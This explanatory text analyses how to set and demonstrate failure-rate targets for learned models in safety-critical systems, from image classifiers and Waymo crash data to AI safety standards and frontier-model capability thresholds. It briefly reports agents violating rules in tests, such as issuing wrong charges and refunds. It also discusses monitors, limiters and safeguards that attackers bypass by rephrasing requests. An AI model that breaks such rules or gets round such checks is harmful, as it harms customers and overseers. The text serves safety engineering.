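A learned model gets its behaviour from training examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote, and it usually errs often enough for testers to measure its error rate in an afternoon. Nobody has to estimate the probability that an image classifier is perfect, because its mistakes are easy to observe. In 2020 Lohn compared such error rates with the safety levels for aircraft, cars and industrial plant, and found the error rates several orders of magnitude too high. The gap remains for a model working alone. How much it matters depends on what counts as a failure and what else in the system could prevent harm.

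### Ten images a second

Lohn used the levels as a rough guide and looked first at ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had competed for years. The best models of the time got the right label on their first guess for somewhat less than 90% of the photographs, and within five guesses for a percentage in the high nineties. If these error rates are read as pfds, the five-guess rate of a few percent reaches SIL 1, the lowest grade, while the first-guess rate of more than 10% doesn't reach any.

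The comparison gets much worse for a system that works continuously. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. Suppose that the system may fail once in 1,000 hours, which is the figure aviation applies to minor failure conditions:

allowed errors per image = 0.001 per hour ÷ 36,000 images per hour ≈ 0.00000003

To meet the aviation target, the classifier would need an accuracy of 0.99999997, or one mistake in 36 million images. SIL 1 is a hundred times stricter. At its actual error rate, a 2020 classifier could have met the aviation target only by classifying about one image every ten hours if allowed five guesses per image, or one every hundred hours if allowed one guess.

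Lohn conceded that this demand might be unfair, since classifiers already sort ImageNet photographs better than people do. But engineers have spent a century designing critical systems around human error, and they can't yet treat a model like a licensed human operator. Lohn concluded that AI's unreliability was a more immediate problem than the difficulty of testing it.

### Blur, snow and accents

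Lohn doubted both parts of the common claim that AI is brittle, meaning that it works very well within some limits and breaks down outside them. The ImageNet error rates showed that models weren't reliable enough within their limits. An experiment examined how models performed outside those limits, on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data used to train and test a model.

Lohn took 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and degraded them in ten ways, at ten strengths each. Three blurred the photographs, three added noise, two changed the brightness, and two covered parts of the image with blocks. Five well-known neural networks then classified the results without any retraining. In most cases, their accuracy fell gradually as the degradation increased. Many small, scattered blocks reduced accuracy more than one big block of the same total area. Two networks coped comparatively well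 with changes in brightness, and two others with noise.

Lohn thought that this decline was "not so starkly different from humans", but didn't test any people, and cited a study in which people did better than the machines on most kinds of damage. The experiment was also too small to measure error rates close to a safety target. If a network had made no mistakes on 1,000 photographs, that would have shown only that its error rate was below about 0.3%.

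Published results for the speech recognizer Deep Speech 2 were similar. It got 3.1% of words wrong in one set of newspaper readings, compared with 5.0% for people. With real background noise, its error rate rose to 21.6%, compared with 11.8% for people.

The existing safety integrity levels apply per hour or per demand, and Lohn suggested a third kind for out-of-distribution inputs. Certifiers would sort inputs into bands, such as in-distribution, near, somewhat out, far out and very far out. They would then estimate how often each band occurs in service and set an acceptable failure rate for it. The overall failure rate is the usual sum over the operational profile, with bands in place of single inputs.

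The rarest band can account for most of that sum. If 1 image in a million is very far out of distribution, and the model fails on half of those, that band alone contributes 5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per image, about 18 times the total allowed for Lohn's camera. Testers would have to know both the frequency and the failure rate of inputs they have hardly ever seen.

### Error rates in 2026

Models have improved greatly since 2020, and the best ones now fail mostly on tasks that look easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong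 answers, and letting a model reason for longer helped much less on visual perception than on text.

An error rate of 2% to 4% would again fall in the SIL 1 band, as Lohn found for the image classifiers. But the exam isn't a sample of ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models had answered wrong at least once in four tries, so it probably overstates how often a model gets easy questions wrong. Nobody can say by how much without an operational profile, and a general-purpose model has a different one for every user.

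When Ladkin and Littlewood defined the pfd, they assumed that a given input either always makes a program fail or never does. The repeated tries show that a language model may instead answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Its pfd is still well defined, as the sum over all inputs of each input's frequency times the model's chance of failing on it.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied this variation in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a customer database. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made the tools fail at random. Newer models were much more accurate, but overall reliability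 improved only a little. Agents that could do a task often failed on some attempts. They handled tool failures well, but rewording a request without changing its meaning could make some of them fail.

The results on harm were better. The newest models broke far fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity before changing a booking, and few of the remaining violations were severe. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind.

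These reliability scores aren't failure rates. For consistency, Rabanser and colleagues take each task's success rate p and average (2p − 1)² over the tasks. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, and so does an agent that fails every time. They designed the score this way to separate reliability from ability. Predictable failure has advantages, because an owner can keep the agent away from tasks it always fails, but a certifier needs to know how often harm will occur.

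The paper compares its safety measure with SIL 4, which it puts at 1 dangerous failure in 100,000 demands (the strict end of the band), and with aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours. Its experiment was far too small to test either target. Even if an agent had completed all 130 customer-service runs without a failure, the result would at best support a failure rate below 2.3%. The actual evidence would be weaker, because five runs of the same task aren't five independent demands.

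### When a wrong label is dangerous

Lohn's figure of one mistake in 36 million images would be the right target if every wrong label were a dangerous failure, but wrong labels often aren't dangerous. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) considers a car that has to stop at stop signs. If its classifier reports a sign where there is none, the car stops unnecessarily, which is a nuisance and might cause a rear-end collision. But the failure this function exists to prevent is missing a real sign. Kläs and colleagues count a miss as dangerous only if the classifier gives no warning that it may be wrong, because with a warning the car can slow down or use another source of information.

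Successive images also resemble one another. A car that approaches a stop sign for five seconds takes 50 images of it. Suppose the classifier misses a sign in 1 image out of 100, and the car stops if the classifier sees the sign in at least half of the images. If the misses are independent, the car will almost never drive through. If they all come from something about the particular sign, such as a branch hanging in front of it, the classifier will miss that sign in all 50 images, and the car will drive through 1 stop sign in 100. Because the same error rate per image can lead to such different results, testers need the failure rate per stop sign, which they can get only from recordings of whole approaches.

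Correlation between errors counts both for and against Lohn's calculation. A classifier with a 1% error rate makes 360 mistakes an hour at ten images a second, but if the mistakes come in runs of 50, there are only about seven separate events an hour. However, those 50 images then protect against a miss little better than one image would.

Other parts of the car may catch the mistake. A digital map of stop signs would help when a branch hides one, though perhaps not with a temporary sign at roadworks, which may be missing from the map and also look unusual to the camera. Lohn allowed for combining systems in this way, but warned that a fallback isn't always possible. For example, a passenger can't take over in a car without a steering wheel.

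### A target for a stop-sign detector

It makes more sense to derive a model's reliability target from the tolerable probability of an accident. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) do this in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, using methods from the chemical industry. A team goes through the system's intended behaviour and asks what would happen if there were too much, too little or none of something. It links each cause to its consequences, builds a fault tree from those chains, puts the tolerable probability at the top and divides it among the components. Dong and colleagues find no accepted standard for setting that probability for learning systems, but they think the most promising choice is to compare the system with an average human.

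Suppose that people will accept a car that drives into the path of crossing traffic at 1 stop sign in a million. Traffic is crossing at 1 sign in 20, and the map lacks 1 sign in 100, independently of what the camera sees. Then:

tolerable miss rate = 0.000001 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01) = 0.002

The classifier may miss 1 stop sign in 500, which is also the target in Kläs and colleagues' example. This target is about 70,000 times looser than one mistake in 36 million.

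They ask for 99.99% confidence and assume a test set of 100,000 images of stop signs on German public roads. At exactly the target, the classifier would miss about 200 of them. To show with that much confidence that it does better, it must miss fewer than 149. They then adjust the miss rate that the tests have to demonstrate:

| What the argument takes into account | Miss rate that tests must stay below |
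|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.0020 |
| 1 use in 2,000 is outside the intended conditions, such as in France or with a redesigned sign | 0.0015 |
| A monitor catches at least 30% of misses while driving | 0.0021 |
| Satellite positioning detects nearly all driving abroad, half of the out-of-scope use | 0.0025 |
| 1 test image in 1,000 has a wrong label | 0.0015 |

Each row includes the adjustments from the rows above it. Kläs and colleagues assume that the classifier always fails outside its intended conditions, because nobody can test it on a representative sample of all other conditions. They advise makers to use general detectors of unfamiliar inputs but, for the same reason, assume no benefit from them in the calculation. The calculation can count satellite positioning, because engineers can estimate how often it detects that a car has crossed a border.

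The last row sets a limit on what tests can show. Kläs and colleagues cautiously assume that every wrong label hides a miss, so they add the labelling error to the miss rate. With 1 wrong label in 1,000, no test on those images could support a target below 1 in 1,000, however many images there were. Demonstrating a rate of one mistake in 36 million this way would require labellers who make mistakes even less often. Undetected use outside the intended conditions sets a similar minimum on the failure rate that can be demonstrated. The method therefore works for a component with a modest target inside a well-protected system, but not for one that has to be extremely reliable by itself.

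### From test images to the road

Engineers can measure the failure rate of a learned model, which they can't do for ordinary critical software, but they know much less about how the model was developed. Given 100,000 labelled images, a tester can find out in minutes whether a classifier misses 1 stop sign in 500, which no amount of review would show.

Reviews and coverage tests reveal much less about a learned model than about conventional software. As Lohn points out, the designer of conventional braking software decides how it should respond to each sensor reading, and colleagues can check those decisions in the code. Nobody makes such decisions for a learned model before it is in use. Processing a single photograph runs practically every statement in a neural network's program, so complete statement coverage, which DO-178C requires at level C, provides almost no evidence of how the network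 will handle the next photograph. Careful data collection and training can produce a better model with fewer faults, but they do not show how often the remaining faults will cause a failure, so Kläs and colleagues base the numerical part of their case on specification, testing and operation.

The measured rate holds only for the operational profile of the test. Suppose that snow partly covers 1 sign in 1,000 in the test images, and that the classifier misses a tenth of those. These misses add only 0.0001 to its miss rate. In a winter month when snow partly covers 1 sign in 20, they add 0.005, which is two and a half times the target, even though the model hasn't changed. Test sets also tend to have the wrong profile from the start. Dong and colleagues note that developers normally collect similar numbers of examples in each category so that the model learns all of them, whereas some categories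 are far more common than others on the road.

Their own method tries to correct for this. It divides all possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same true label, and calculates:

probability of a wrong label = the sum, over all cells, of (chance that the next input falls in the cell × share of the cell that the model gets wrong)

An engineer can estimate the first factor from operating data and update it when conditions change, without testing the model again. Estimating the second involves testing the model on many slightly altered inputs within each cell, so the result also includes failures that small disturbances cause.

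Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on a toy problem in which each input is a point in a square, perhaps standing for a red or green traffic light. The model got 1.8% of ordinary test points wrong, but the method, using 62,500 cells, estimated an error rate of 0.49%. One possible reason for the lower figure is that many cells contain no data and therefore have no known true label. In those cells the method treats the model's most frequent answer as correct, so it counts consistent errors there as successes.

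Real images have so many possible cells that Dong and colleagues compress the images into a few features and check only a sample of the cells. They also assume that successive inputs are independent, which isn't true of 50 images of the same stop sign.

### 271 million miles

Automated driving avoids many of these difficulties because a fleet's crash record covers the whole system in its real surroundings, but demonstrating safety this way takes a great deal of driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the failure-free bound, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 test cars about 12 and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating a death rate close to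 the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that makers couldn't establish the cars' safety by test driving alone before selling them.

Ten years later one company has nearly covered the first distance, with paying passengers. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with what average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. From the percentages and differences that it publishes, the numbers of crashes come to about:

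| Kind of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,025 | 185 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 435 | 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Chance can't explain the differences in the first two rows. The third row has only about three crashes, but even its 95% upper limit, just under eight, is 87% below the number expected if the human figure is right.

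Most of the doubt is about that human figure. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data are much harder to sort through for automated vehicles than for human drivers. Waymo also makes the comparison itself, although Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review and the fleet's crash data go to federal safety authorities.

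In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published its own study of Waymo's crashes, providing an outside check on the company's figures. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. This advantage is smaller than the one Waymo reports for injuries, but the two figures cover different kinds of crashes, and both favour Waymo by a wide margin.

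An average crash rate across cities can still hide a poor record in one of them. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception in the IIHS results. Austin accounts for about 8% of Waymo's driverless miles, so even a poor record there would hardly change the average. The measured rate depends on the operational profile, so it also might not hold in a new city or a first snowy winter.

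Empty cars make the injury figures look slightly better. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. A crash can't injure anyone inside an empty car, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. But if half of all injuries normally occur in the other vehicle or on the pavement, driving half of the miles empty would cut injuries by only about a quarter, far less than the 82% reduction observed. Airbag deployments depend less on who is inside, and they fell by as much as injuries did.

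At 25 miles an hour, the 271.3 million miles take about 10.9 million hours. Human drivers would have had about five serious or fatal crashes per million hours, which is in the SIL 1 band. Waymo's three crashes correspond to about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band, as is the 95% upper limit. The comparison is only rough, because crashes undercount dangerous failures, as they did on the railways, and some of these crashes were other drivers' fault. Even with no crashes, these 10.9 million hours, the largest record of driverless operation, would have been too few to support SIL 3.

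### What the record says about deaths

Waymo (2026) counts crashes with serious and fatal injuries together, so at most about three of its crashes were fatal. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. If Waymo had caused none, the 95% upper limit on its rate would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human average. With one death, it would need about 435 million miles to bring that limit down to the human average.

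The national rate may also be the wrong comparison, because it includes country roads and motorways. Quartz reports analysts' objection that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has mapped in advance. If human drivers kill fewer people per mile on those roads, the required distance grows in proportion.

The serious injuries provide better, though indirect, evidence. Human drivers would have had about 58 serious or fatal crashes, roughly one in twenty of them fatal. For Waymo's death rate to equal theirs, nearly all of its serious crashes would have to kill someone. That would be strange, but a rare and violent kind of failure could cause it, such as a car failing to recognize an overturned lorry and hitting it at full speed. Inferring the death rate from serious injuries assumes a normal ratio between deaths and lesser harm, much as Short assumed a ratio between signalling failures and train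 accidents. The assumption is safer for Waymo because serious injuries and deaths result from the same kinds of collision.

### After a software update

The crash data begin in September 2020, according to the file names in the release notes of Waymo (2025). Waymo has changed its software many times since then, so no single version has driven close to 271 million miles. Strictly, the count of failure-free miles behind the bound restarts with each version.

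How long it takes to test a new software version depends on the claim. Waymo reported earlier in 2026 that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. If the whole fleet received a new version on the same day, it would have about three injury crashes in the first week at Waymo's past rate, compared with about 15 for human drivers over the same distance. A week or two would be enough to see whether the new version was still clearly better. Showing with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers on serious injuries would take 14 million miles without one, or three and a half weeks. The same test for deaths would take 275 million miles, or about 16 months, and the software will have changed long before then.

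A company that updates its cars every month can therefore renew its claim about injuries with data from each new version, but its claim about deaths always relies partly on data from older versions. Conservative Bayesian inference can transfer some confidence from the old versions to the new one, but this is harder when the update retrains a model.

The effect of a bad update can take a long time to show up in cumulative totals. Waymo's reported reduction in serious and fatal crashes rose from 92% to 94% and then 95% over successive reports, which suggests that nothing has gone badly wrong, but the fleet drove only about 50 million miles between the last two reports. At its long-run rate, it would be expected to have about half a serious crash over that distance. If an update had tripled the rate, there would still have been an even chance of seeing at most one serious crash.

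Less severe crashes give an earlier warning. The same 50 million miles produce about 14 crashes in which an airbag deploys, and a rise to more than 40 would be obvious. This warning works only for faults that also cause less severe crashes. A fault triggered only by a citywide power cut would leave both counts unchanged until there was a power cut.

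## How do new standards and rules for AI deal with the missing number?

Crash records can show whether a fleet of driverless cars is safer than human drivers, but only after the cars have driven for years. A company that wants to put a learned model into an emergency shutdown system or an aircraft has to persuade an assessor beforehand, and until recently it had hardly any standard to follow. Makers of ordinary software rarely had to show a failure rate, but several of the new standards call for a measured one for the learned component. None of them sets a target rate, so the maker has to work it out from the risk of the whole system.

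### From a near-ban to three classes

Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI at all, for four reasons: training data specify a model's behaviour only implicitly, nobody can review a trained model as they would code, the model isn't simple enough to understand, and it may behave unexpectedly if its training data were incomplete. The text of the standard is less absolute. Its table of software architecture techniques mentions AI only as a way of correcting faults, and recommends against that use from SIL 2 upwards.

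Later guidance avoided the problem. *AI at work* (2021) reports that ISO and IEC discussed machines with AI in a 2020 document on trustworthiness, but for safety-critical functions they only referred readers to conventional safeguards such as light barriers.

The first detailed guidance was ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, which is still current. India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It offers advice rather than requirements. An engineer who follows it starts by giving each use of AI a usage level, which describes how the AI could affect a safety function. On the chemical tank, the levels might look like this:

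| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions | A network decides when to open the vent |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A network looks for signs of wear in the pressure sensor |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A model helps to write or test the vent program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A learned controller runs the reactor and changes how often the pressure passes the limit |
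| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model on a separate computer forecasts sales |

The engineer then assigns a technology class, which depends on whether anyone knows how to justify that kind of AI.

Class I covers AI that existing safety standards can handle. For example, the vent might need to open at a lower pressure when the tank is hot, and a program fits a straight line to test data to find out how much lower. The resulting formula contains two numbers, which engineers can check against the chemistry before treating the formula as ordinary code.

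Class II covers AI that existing standards can handle only in part, but for which other methods can cover the rest. TR 5469 gives the example of a warehouse robot that must stop when something is in its way. Cameras feed a neural network that estimates the distance to everything in view, and ordinary code checks whether anything is too close. Nobody can review the network line by line, but engineers can define what a correct distance image is, test the network over a stated range of scenes, and compare the results with existing standards for safety sensors.

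In class III, no known set of methods is good enough. A plausible example is a general-purpose language model that reads the alarms and the shift log and decides by itself whether to vent the tank. Nobody can list the texts it might receive or say how it should respond to each. TR 5469 has no route for such a model except at usage level D, where it can't affect the safety function.

A technology can move from class III to class II if somebody finds a way to justify it. One product can also contain parts from different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be class I even if the trained network is class II or III. A model may keep learning in service only at level D.

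Neither the class nor the level is a SIL. A class II network at level A1 is classified the same way whether the function needs SIL 1 or SIL 4, although SIL 4 is a thousand times more demanding.

### A number for the network, and more tables

TR 5469 accepts that testing can't give a hard upper limit on a model's error rate. Testing can only give a limit with a stated confidence, for a stated distribution of inputs. Where a proof is impossible, the maker should derive an acceptable failure rate from the system's target, then use that rate and the required confidence to choose the size of the test. If the warehouse robot's network may overlook one person in 1,000, the failure-free bound requires 3,000 realistic encounters in which the network overlooks nobody.

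The document recommends adding extra examples of rare but very harmful events, so that their share of the data reflects their risk instead of their frequency. This helps engineers find faults, but the test no longer follows the operational profile. Testers therefore have to weight their results back to the real frequencies before they calculate a failure rate.

An annex also lists work at three grades of strictness. For robustness, the lowest grade includes ordinary precautions against overfitting (learning the quirks of the training data). The middle grade adds training on deliberately disturbed inputs, and the highest adds a calculation of how much disturbance the model can tolerate. For data, the middle grade includes pairwise coverage, in which every pair of relevant conditions occurs somewhere. Pairwise coverage is feasible because ten attributes such as weather and lighting, with four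 values each, give about a million combinations but only 720 pairs. A fault that appears only when snow, dusk and an overhanging branch combine can still be missed.

Nobody has calculated how many failures the stricter work prevents, and the same is true of IEC's tables of techniques for ordinary software. But if the reliability target is modest, someone testing a learned model can at least measure what the work achieved.

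### What the third edition of IEC 61508 covers

The third edition of IEC 61508, which should appear in early 2027, adopts the three classes under the name "software technology classes". The draft of Part 1 applies the standard to class I as it stands, and to class II only with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, a note says only that a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs the software. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise the hardware running a class III model as SIL 3, and a buyer might easily assume the whole product is SIL 3.

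IEC's draft of Part 3, on software, is inconsistent with Part 1 because a garbled sentence includes classes I, II and III in the scope of Part 3. This looks like an editing mistake, but if it is still in the published edition, suppliers of class III software will be able to quote it.

TS 22440 will turn much of the advice in TR 5469 into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German listing for Part 1, describes requirements for AI inside a safety function, for conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled machine, and for AI used as a development tool. Makers are to use them alongside the existing safety standards for their industry. The series isn't finished, and Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* series, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The new IEC 61508 may therefore come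 out before the document its treatment of class II depends on. Until both exist, a maker of class II systems will have to agree much of the evidence with its assessor.

### Cars

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document ISO issues before it has a full standard. PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which deals with dangers that arise when nothing in the car has broken. It covers random hardware errors and systematic errors, and adds "output insufficiencies", where a model gives a wrong or inadequate answer. The new term is useful because a classifier can miss a snow-covered sign with no broken hardware and perhaps no programming mistake.

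The maker derives safety requirements for the model from the hazards of the whole car, makes them measurable where possible, then uses data, tests and design to argue that the model meets them. There is no standard failure rate for a learned component at any ASIL. ISO registered proposals for two new parts in February 2026, one on concepts and one on general requirements (ISO, 2026), so the document is likely to change.

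### Aircraft

EASA, the European aviation regulator, sorts AI by how much authority people keep. At level 1 the AI assists a person, at level 2 it works with one, and at level 3 it acts largely alone. EASA's 2024 concept paper gave guidance for levels 1 and 2. Its central idea is "learning assurance", a counterpart to the development assurance of DO-178C. Applicants must justify their data, control the training, and show that a model's results on test data will carry over to service. They must also choose measurable performance targets and relate them to the aircraft system's safety assessment.

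In November 2025 EASA began to turn this guidance into rules with a formal proposal, which was open for comment until February 2026. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2 and models that learn from fixed data. It leaves out level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write many aviation standards, are preparing a joint process standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. It was still a draft when EASA published its proposal. The draft ties the required work to the assurance level, as DO-178C does, and covers only models whose training ends before they enter service.

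### Weapons

According to AcqNotes, a reference site on American defence purchasing, engineers must assess the hazards of AI and autonomous weapons within the ordinary safety process of MIL-STD-882E, which the Department of Defense last amended in September 2023. That process has no special tasks for learned models. In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a 2024 briefing from the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command, Mutuel thought the Army's current safety requirements were probably not suited to AI. The command was revising its own software regulation to adapt the level-of-rigor process, and AI was a listed topic for MIL-STD-882F.

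Suppose a learned model checks camera images for crew near the rocket launcher before it permits firing. The model gets a criticality index in the usual way, but the tasks the index requires don't suit it well. At index 1 the developers have to analyse the code, but analysing a neural network's code yields almost no information.

Mutuel recommends supplementing the usual work with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). For each control action, analysts ask whether harm could follow if it is missing, is given at all, comes at the wrong time, lasts too long or stops too soon. The method suits learned models because it doesn't assume that a part has failed. It produces requirements and test cases, but no probabilities. The command expected to approve AI only up to the point where a person can still override its decisions.

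| Scheme | Failure rate for the learned part | What sets the work | Main evidence | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR 5469 | Derived from the system's target | Usage level and technology class | Tests, data coverage, system design | Class III, except at usage level D |
| IEC 61508, third edition (drafts) | Left to TS 22440 for class II | Systematic capability | Existing techniques, plus TS 22440 | Class III software, according to Part 1 |
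| ISO/PAS 8800 | Derived by the maker | Hazards of the vehicle and the ASIL | A safety argument based on data, tests and design | Mopeds and some special vehicles |
| EASA's proposal | Performance targets chosen by the applicant | Assurance level and AI level | Learning assurance | Level 3 and reinforcement learning |
| ARP6983/ED-324 (draft) | None fixed for each level | Assurance level | Process objectives for data and models | Models that learn in service |
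| US Army aviation | None | Criticality index | Analysis, tests and STPA | Decisions that nobody can override |

### Keeping the model out of the safety function

The usual way to use AI in a dangerous plant is to assign the safety function to a separate system. In October 2026, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* described a model that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows the result to operators. An independent emergency shutdown with conventional logic performs the safety function. The designers therefore place the model at usage level D, which requires no failure rate for the model and even allows it to update itself while running.

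The model could still hurt someone, because an operator who trusts a display that shows clear air might walk into the gas. MIL-STD-882E classes a display as semi-autonomous if an operator must act on it immediately, and gives it an index of 1, the most critical, if people could die. The same display could therefore rank lowest in one scheme and highest in the other, because the usage level depends only on the model's effect on the shutdown.

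A model that runs the plant affects the safety function more directly. The vent on the chemical tank needs a pfd of 0.0005 because the pressure passes the limit once in ten years. Suppose the owner installs a learned controller that gets more product out of the reactor but lets the pressure pass the limit once a year. Then:

required pfd = 0.00005 per year ÷ 1 per year = 0.00005

The vent now has to be SIL 4 instead of SIL 3, although the vent itself hasn't changed. To keep the old vent, the owner has to show that the controller causes no more than one overpressure in ten years. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 30 plant-years without a failure, which 30 similar plants could collect in one year. This is a realistic target for a learned model. It is also far easier to test than the vent's own target, which the model would have to meet if it decided when to open the vent.

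### Monitors and limiters

Designers can also put a conventional program between the model and the machine. TR 5469 describes a monitor that checks the model's inputs or outputs and switches to a simpler controller, or cuts the power, when something looks wrong. A limiter, sometimes called a safety cage, allows any model output within a range that engineers have shown to be safe. The conventional program has to meet the high SIL, and the model needs a low one or none.

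A limiter has to allow for momentum. If pressure keeps rising for a few seconds after the feed valve closes, the limiter must act before the pressure reaches the danger point. Engineers can calculate the states from which the backup controller can still recover, and set the limiter to take over at the edge of that range. The calculated range is usually cautious. If it is too narrow, the machine just follows the limiter, and the owner gains nothing from the model.

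This design works well when danger is easy to recognize and stopping is safe. A warehouse robot can cut its motors, but an aircraft can't stop in the middle of a landing, so its backup controller has to be able to land it. Handing control to a person doesn't always work either. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who doesn't notice black ice, can't see why the car is driving so carefully, and takes over.

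The other difficulty is that a monitor may need the same ability as the model. A pressure sensor is enough to detect that a tank is in danger, but a monitor has to find a pedestrian itself to detect that a camera system has missed one. Both worked examples in TR 5469, the robot and a car with a camera, put the network at usage level A1, inside the safety function.

Suppose a network misses 1 pedestrian in 500, but the car is allowed to miss only 1 in 10 million. The monitor then has to catch all but 1 in 20,000 of the pedestrians the network missed, and these are the hard cases, in poor light or behind parked cars. If somebody could build a monitor that good, it would make more sense to use it as the detector.

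Designers can use a monitor that only detects unfamiliar inputs and slows the car down, but it will be less reliable. TR 5469 warns that simple limits on inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data when the input is as complex as an image. The model's own confidence is also unreliable, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. A learned monitor may do better, but its maker must justify a second network and show that it is independent enough of the first.

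The document also suggests a vote among several independently trained networks, on the assumption that they are unlikely to fail on the same cases. Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs gives reason to doubt this, and a snow-covered sign is hard for any camera-based network to recognize. Adding radar may help more than adding another network, because the same snow may not cause both the camera and the radar to fail.

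For agents that use software tools, doing nothing is often a safe fallback. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring how often an agent takes unsafe actions, whether it waits for confirmation, and whether a person can interrupt it. These measures could serve as evidence in a safety analysis. For example, a person can easily stop an agent that must ask before paying an invoice, as long as they read the request before agreeing.

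### Graded levels for general-purpose AI

A SIL is assigned to a function, and a general-purpose model has no single function. Developers have therefore mostly graded models' capabilities and the safeguards those capabilities require. In 2023 Anthropic named its AI Safety Levels after laboratory biosafety levels. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework used "High" and "Critical" capability levels, and Google DeepMind has defined "critical capability levels". If tests suggest, for instance, that a model could give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, the developer must add stronger safeguards before releasing it.

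This resembles a design assurance level because the possible harm determines the precautions, and nobody has to show how often the precautions fail. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI follows the same pattern. Developers who sign it define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add estimates of risk.

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses whether developers should also set numerical limits on risk. Such a limit refers directly to the harm that people care about, and it allows comparison between, say, biological and cyber risks. It also makes developers state how much risk they accept, which a capability level does not. But estimates of these risks are unreliable, developers have an incentive to make them low, and there is no agreement on how much risk is acceptable. The paper recommends using risk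 thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

The chemical tank's formula shows why they hesitate. Suppose that society would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that somebody causes a catastrophe with a model's help. Waiting for evidence is hopeless, since the failure-free bound would require 30,000 years without one. So an analyst has to break the risk into parts. If ten people a year make a serious attempt, and 1 in 100 would succeed with unrestricted help, then:

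allowed failure probability of the safeguards = 0.0001 ÷ (10 × 0.01) = 0.001

Testers could try 3,000 harmful requests and see whether the safeguards stop them all, but real attackers will rephrase a request until something works. The number of attempts and their chance of success are guesses. The acceptable failure rate is one in 100,000 attempts if both guesses are ten times too low, and one in ten if both are ten times too high.
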